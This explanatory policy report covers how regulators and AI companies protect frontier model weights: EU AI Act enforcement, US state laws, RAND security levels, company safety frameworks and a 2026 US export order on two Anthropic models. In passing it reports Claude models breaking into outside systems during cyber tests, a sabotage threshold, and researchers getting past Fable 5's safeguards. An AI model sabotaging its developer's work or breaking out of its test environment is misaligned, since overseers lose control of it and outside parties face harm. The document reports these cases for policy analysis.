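The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

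On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. So the classification already determines which questions a company has to answer.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents involving their models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has said it prefers technical discussions with companies and will use its formal powers when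 these discussions fall short.

### California and New York

Two American states have laws on frontier models, and both started from a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders. They must also report the theft of weights to the state, but only if it causes death or injury. A foreign government that quietly copied a model would not trigger this duty, whereas the EU requires developers to report the theft itself.

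New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required developers to report the theft, accidental release or "escape" of weights within 72 hours if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. It would also have covered some models distilled from frontier models, which a threshold based only on a count of operations can miss. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and kept the 72-hour deadline.

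Neither state copied the EU's procedures for contesting a classification or for designating models below the threshold. California instead requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year starting in 2027.

### Whether rebuttal repairs a fixed number

A company with an unremarkable model can use rebuttal to leave the class, but the Commission has to examine each case, which becomes a poor use of its staff if most models above the threshold need an exception. The independent experts the Commission appointed to lead drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability and make rebuttal fast and reliable.

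France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism (Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold as one of the Commission's priorities for the year and work on the criteria for systemic risk as something to postpone (LexisNexis (2026), *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25.

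Raising the threshold would reduce the paperwork, but it would also miss more of the capable models that take little compute to train. Rebuttal cannot correct this error, because a provider below the threshold has no presumption to rebut. The Commission can bring these models in only by designating them, which requires it to discover each model and gather evidence about it. The drafters endorsed a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. A year later the evaluation unit had 36, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' compute figures and test results.

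A low threshold with a quick rebuttal process would probably work better than a high threshold, provided that the Commission has enough staff to find risky models that fall below it. More staff would not fix a flaw in the rebuttal itself, however. Under the guidelines, the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and this standard is expected to rise as the field improves. A company that trains a model in 2028 equal to the best of 2026 could correctly argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. If the Commission agreed, Article 55 would no longer require the company to protect the weights, even if they could help someone build a weapon and nobody had published a model that could do the same.

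## How AI companies set security levels for their own weights

AI companies wrote rules for protecting their weights before governments did. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Under both policies, protection depends on whether a model has specific dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a weapon, so a model does not lose protection just because stronger models appear. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, provides the usual standard for measuring that protection.

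### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill, staff, time and money, and defined a security level to match each class. The researchers identified 38 distinct routes to the weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

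| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough means of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
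| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. A system at SL4 should probably defeat most of the operations in its class, but one at SL5 only "could plausibly" do so.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Later work has concentrated on making it possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the first revision of a proposed standard, argues that AI data centres need their own security requirements, which must let researchers work productively and must change as the technology does.

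Even if a company secures its weights, a rival that learns its training methods may be able to train an equivalent model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to these methods, which an employee can reveal in a short conversation.

A company has to work out who would gain from stealing a particular model, because RAND's scale does not specify which models need which security level. A small group that wants a biological weapon but lacks the expertise might gain a great deal from a model's patient advice, while a state with its own weapons laboratories would gain less. The state would gain more than the small group from a model that speeds up AI research, because only an organisation with a great many chips can make full use of it.

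### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft. Until then, all of Anthropic's models had run under ASL-2, which it described as defending the weights against opportunistic theft.

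A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also needed ASL-3 if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below this threshold.

The most informative test was a trial with human participants, which Anthropic described in the system card it published with the Claude 4 models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, and other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic compared the average scores of the plans:

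uplift = score with the model / score without it

The control group averaged 25% (±13 percentage points). The group with Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of the two new models, averaged 42% (±11), and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13). Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged that an uplift of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

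Opus 4 passed with a measured uplift of 2.53, but the margins of error were too wide to show that the model was safely below the threshold. If the true averages were 38% for the control group and 50% for the Opus 4 group, the uplift would be only 1.3. If they were 12% and 76%, it would be 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range between them includes both of Anthropic's cut-offs.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. However, the trial tested written plans, and the report describes the real processes as skill-intensive and prone to failure, so the trial may have overstated how much practical help the model gave.

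Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model needed those protections, and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. This seems a sensible response to an inconclusive result when the burden of protection is manageable. A false alarm would mean some extra security work for the company and an occasional refusal of a legitimate question for some customers, while a missed danger could be far worse.

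### The attackers that ASL-3 leaves out

Under the deployment standard, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that read questions and answers and block those that could contribute to a biological weapon. The company raised its security at the same time because a thief would get the weights without the classifiers.

Anthropic lists more than 100 security controls. For instance, two people must authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved software. A less common control relies on the large size of the weights file. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so copying them takes a long time and shows up as unusual traffic. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but a file as large as Kimi K3's would take two weeks to copy at 10 megabits a second. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected to tighten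 them until a thief would be very unlikely to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed.

The standard was meant to protect against criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hackers who attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic argued that the model would add little to what these attackers could already do.

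On May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard further. The previous version of the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft. The changelog adds that few employees could manage a theft anyway.

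One weakness in this reasoning is that an employee who steals the weights can post them online, permanently giving everyone a model without safeguards. A jailbreak also reaches many people, but Anthropic expects to counter a new one within days or weeks. The exclusion is easier to defend if the thief would keep the weights or sell them to a single buyer, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the changelog why that is more likely.

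Excluding state hackers raises a similar problem. A government with no interest in the weights' biological knowledge might steal them for commercial reasons or to study them, and fail to protect its copy. The gang or terrorist group that ASL-3 was designed to stop could then get that copy.

### What replaced the pause commitment

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to stop if it could not put the required protections in place. The Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that SL4 security became a recommendation for the whole industry, while Anthropic kept all its existing protections.

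Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. A board member quoted by Semafor preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

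The Opus 4 decision had exposed another problem with the old rule. Anthropic could treat an inconclusive test as positive at ASL-3 because it was able to build the protections. At a level that required defences against a determined state, the same rule could have halted training for years because of an ambiguous result.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. The first covers models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better for these models. The second covers models that could replace the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind. Here Anthropic promises protections at least as strong for a wider set of uses, but no higher level of weight security, though it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. The third covers models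 that could sabotage the company's own work. The fourth covers models that automate research, and Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. The company itself plans to carry out ambitious security research projects and to log and analyse all critical AI development.

Anthropic still ties its weight security to capability thresholds, but above ASL-3 this is mostly a recommendation to the industry. It makes a firmer promise for two situations. If Anthropic is about to have a model that passes the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are worse. Neither promise applies when several companies are at a similar stage and at least one is careless, which is the situation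 Anthropic expects.

Anthropic has replaced its general pause commitment with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which it sets goals and grades its own progress, and Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports cover its most capable unreleased models as well as public ones, which matters for theft because a company may use its best model internally for months before selling it. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to its leading model and said staff were already using the stronger one heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

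Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including its pledge not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. A company can more easily stay honest about a goal than about a pledge it will break under pressure, but only if the goal measures the right thing. In April 2026, one of the first goals Anthropic marked as achieved was launching its security research projects. Launching a project does not make the weights safer, and the company has since replaced this goal with more detailed ones.

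### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels of danger. A model at the "High" level could substantially increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires security controls for it, including restricted access, monitoring and outside audits. A model at the "Critical" level could create new routes to such harm. OpenAI has not yet defined the security this level would require and says it will halt further development until it has.

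Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* is the only one of the three to give a RAND security level for each dangerous capability.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main abilities tracked | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research |
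| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and a separate trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Weight security | ASL-3 maintained; about SL4 recommended to the industry for new weapons and automated research | "High" controls; development stops at "Critical" until the company defines the controls | About SL2 for weapons and hacking, SL3 for faster AI research, SL4 for automated AI research |

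The companies disagree about how much protection the same ability needs. For a model that could help with biological weapons, Google recommends security that stops a skilled individual looking for easy targets (SL2). Anthropic's ASL-3 is meant to stop organised criminals and terrorists, who seem more likely to steal such a model. Google's levels are minimums, though, and a company of its size may well protect all its weights better than SL2 requires.

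OpenAI measures the biological help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model that was dangerous in 2025 still counts as dangerous in 2028, even if similar models have become common. This avoids the weakness in the EU's relative test, but a company may keep guarding weights after others have published equivalent ones.

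All three companies allow themselves some flexibility if rivals are less careful. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer. Google warns that its measures will help society only if others adopt similar ones. This argument from marginal risk, that one company's safeguards matter less when others lack them, is weaker for weights because a developer can still tighten the safeguards on a chatbot it released carelessly, but nobody can do that for stolen weights.

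In July 2025, OpenAI applied its framework's precautionary rule to ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a web browser, and treated it as "High" for biological risk without definite evidence that it had reached that level. The framework also guided OpenAI's decision a few weeks later to publish the weights of gpt-oss.

### Restricting Claude Mythos to selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected partners, mostly technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers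 had similar tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". The US government also restricted two Anthropic models that month.

Anthropic made this decision even though its policy has no threshold for hacking ability, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track. Its list of dangerous abilities concentrated on weapons and AI research, reflecting the company's concerns when it wrote the list. Anthropic could still act because its staff tested the model broadly and its managers were willing to forgo sales. A company that did only what its thresholds required might have released the model.

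Restricting access to Mythos Preview did not directly protect its weights, and it made them a more attractive target for theft. Before April, a criminal group could have bought access to Anthropic's leading models and tried to get around the safeguards. It could not buy access to Mythos Preview, so stealing the weights was one of the few ways left to get the model's capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April.

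### When tests no longer rule a threshold out

Most capability tests are better at showing that a model is harmless than that it is dangerous. A model that fails a virology exam is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult laboratory procedure, but one that passes may still be of little help, because the procedure takes practical skill that the exam doesn't measure. Once every new model passes, the exam can't show how they differ. The company then has to either run trials with human participants, which are slow and tend to have wide margins of error, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold.

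In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it would have had to do above the threshold. Anthropic had handled Opus 4 the same way, applying the stricter rule when the test was inconclusive.

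Anthropic then changed what it measured. A model meets the current research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole meets it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. If ability normally grows as much in a year as it would from a ninefold increase in training compute, a doubled rate is equivalent to an increase of

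9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

Models can't max out a rate of progress as they can an exam, but the rate takes time to measure. By the time benchmark scores show that it has doubled, the research behind them is months old and the company already has the resulting models. Anthropic therefore counts the threshold as met if it expects the doubling, and on November 10, 2026, it counted the threshold as met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing in which Anthropic announced this decision, which it based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

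The two statements are compatible, but together they leave a gap in the policy. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. The November finding concerned the company's progress and named no model, so on a literal reading the threshold has been crossed but the review is still optional.

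### Delaying training to improve security

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

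By acting on a forecast of a model's abilities, Anthropic could improve its security before there were weights to steal. Acting early matters because weights become more valuable as training continues. A compute threshold also allows early action, but a forecast can account for better training methods. The drawback is that a forecast gives outsiders no figure to check.

The six-week delay could also have taken up a large part of a company's lead, since Amodei describes leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to alignment and safety. The February policy required neither step, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding pledge.

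But the passage announcing the delay doesn't specify a RAND level or a test that the new security must pass, so only Anthropic can judge in January whether it has succeeded. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had raised this problem in September, when Anthropic announced smaller slowdowns. Adler welcomed them but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

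There is some evidence that security lags behind the level a company assigns. Anthropic introduced its limits on outgoing data in May 2025. In August 2026, after Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. Nobody stole weights, another company ran the test environment where some of the failures happened, and the 2025 limits may not have covered the same clusters. Still, blocking outgoing traffic by default is a fairly basic measure, and Anthropic adopted it more than a year after it began describing its weights as well protected against sophisticated criminals.

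### Companies as their own examiners

A company that sets the threshold, designs the test and grades the result has an interest in finding that its model is safe, and this can matter even if the company doesn't cheat. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and found that some had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic published the finding and thought the omissions were unlikely to have changed the results much. But such omissions make a model look less capable than it is, and a company under pressure to release a model has little reason to look for them.

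An outside reviewer can reveal details that a company's public report leaves out, as happened with Anthropic's rate of progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that early indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, which kept it below the research threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version. Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures, thought the public version understated the acceleration, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's "less than 2" was accurate, but the public report did not show how close the figure was to 2.

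In its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It said it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, which may also publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. Amodei wants legislation requiring frontier developers to have such embedded evaluators.

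Giving an evaluator inside access helps more with selective reporting than with forecasts. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing, among other things, predictions about future models, and the November finding depends on such predictions. Anthropic says the details could help competitors advance faster. This may be true, since RAND also considers training methods worth protecting, but the public then has to trust the evaluator's judgment without seeing the evidence.

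Outside reviewers may also lack the expertise to assess the security of model weights. Anthropic's policy requires them to have significant experience with tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies. Checking whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights takes different skills, closer to those of penetration testers, who are hired to break into company networks. The policy allows Anthropic to divide a report among reviewers by expertise, so it could appoint such people, but the policy does not require it to.

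No company can publish a full account of its defences without helping attackers, but it could let a qualified outsider rate its security on RAND's scale and publish the rating. If the company were rated SL3 but not SL4, governments and customers would know which attackers could probably still steal the weights, and the rating would not reveal how.

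## The June 2026 US order against two Anthropic models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In June the US Commerce Department took over that decision for two newer Anthropic models, telling the company it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use them. The department named the two models in a private letter and did not rely on a compute threshold or a published test. It withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

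### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. The public could use Fable 5, but classifiers blocked requests that might help someone break into computers. Only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive work. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous.

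A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release (Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). But researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past the safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Lawfare's *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*.

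Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. the next day. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident counts as a foreign person, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models that evening for everyone, including Americans.

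Over the next two weeks Anthropic's staff negotiated with officials almost daily, and Lutnick sent two more letters.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence needed for any foreign person, anywhere | Licence needed for any foreign person, anywhere |
| June 26 | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
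| June 30 | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The June 26 letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 that day. On a literal reading, an Anthropic engineer from India could therefore work with Mythos 5 again but still needed a licence for Fable 5, even though it was the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

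### What the government objected to

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg story *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The letter did identify, in legal terms, the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. The letter and officials' later statements suggest that the decision rested on the model's hacking ability, the reported way past its safeguards and the risk that it would reach foreign military intelligence.

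Amazon's report gave the government new information by suggesting that ordinary users might be able to access abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. If the government did test and approve Fable 5 before launch, it already knew roughly what the model could do, so hacking ability alone can't explain the order.

The public never had access to Mythos 5, so the concern about that model was presumably the partners who did. Semafor reported that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. Commerce's later decisions fit this explanation. It released Mythos 5 to organisations it had approved and kept the controls on Fable 5 until Anthropic had improved the safeguards.

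### The two legal grounds

American exporters normally learn from published regulations whether they need a licence. BIS can also tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs one for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions.

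Lutnick's letter also covered deemed exports, meaning releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. The 2025 weights rule had waived its licence requirement for foreign employees of American companies, but the June 12 letter contained no such waiver.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain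 countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22(b) clearly allows a quick private letter, but it concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their nationality. Section 4817 is not tied to particular countries, but four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the section requires. Commerce could reply that interim controls exist for urgent cases.

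Mayer Brown thinks the fear about foreign military intelligence has some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide requirement. BIS justified the worldwide reach of its 2025 rule by arguing that a leaked file can spread anywhere. That argument makes sense for weights but is less convincing for customers who only use the service, because they could share an account but have no copy of the weights to pass on.

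### Controlling a model and controlling access to it

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The distinction matters, even though a model consists of its weights and the code to run them, because export law applies to things that one person can hand to another. The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A file of weights can plausibly meet that definition, but Lutnick named the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items they would be needed for.

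*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three readings of such an order. An order covering only the weights would have a sound legal basis. It would not affect customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would affect foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The order could also cover dangerous outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, on the theory that they are information needed to use hacking software. The broadest reading covers any use of the running model.

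Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects the theory about outputs because Lutnick wrote about the models and did not mention individual answers. It also finds little support for treating access as an export. BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

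BIS had taken a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Under those opinions, remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown notes that such a bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

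Commerce's most plausible counterargument is that distillation lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities through access alone. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can sometimes do this, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If that laborious route doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a company can distil a model with automated requests and needs only the model's abilities, not an exact reconstruction.

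Enforcing the dormant 2025 weights rule would not have solved Commerce's problem, because the rule did not restrict online access and a foreign customer could still have used Fable 5.

### What ended the controls

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards too, it is harder to understand why Commerce needed to stop access to the model on the evening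 of June 12.

A block rate of 99% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The true rate was below 1%, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through will not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of abuse. Much of the protection therefore comes from Anthropic's ability to watch its customers and close accounts.

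In the June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, and to provide computing power for the government's own tests. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

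### Why safeguards are a poor test for weights

The underlying model stayed essentially the same throughout the dispute. The change was in "the layer wrapped around it", according to Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*. Commerce thus treated the same model as too dangerous for foreigners on June 12 and as acceptable on June 30, largely because of a classifier that runs alongside it.

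This is reasonable for a service, since customers always use the model with its classifiers. But stolen weights don't include those safeguards, so a thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the restricted Mythos 5. The European Commission avoids this problem by ignoring safeguards when it decides whether a model has systemic risk.

The wording of the final letter makes the problem worse. Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Read literally, this covers sending the weights abroad as well as letting foreigners use the service. The practical danger is small because Anthropic has strong commercial reasons not to share its weights and general export rules still apply. Still, a better classifier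 on Fable 5 does not justify relaxing controls on the weights. Commerce could have lifted the licence requirement for using the service and kept it for exporting the weights.

### The argument over the danger

Commerce had a serious concern. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the version of the model without safeguards too great a cyber risk for public release. Fable 5's safety therefore depended on safeguards that, according to Amazon, users could get past. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Sacks's account, which Rozenshtein reports, officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

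Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing special. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Since Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, a Chinese intelligence service would probably have little need for an American model to do work that Kimi can do.

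In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It warned that recalling models over such narrow flaws would essentially halt new releases across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter.

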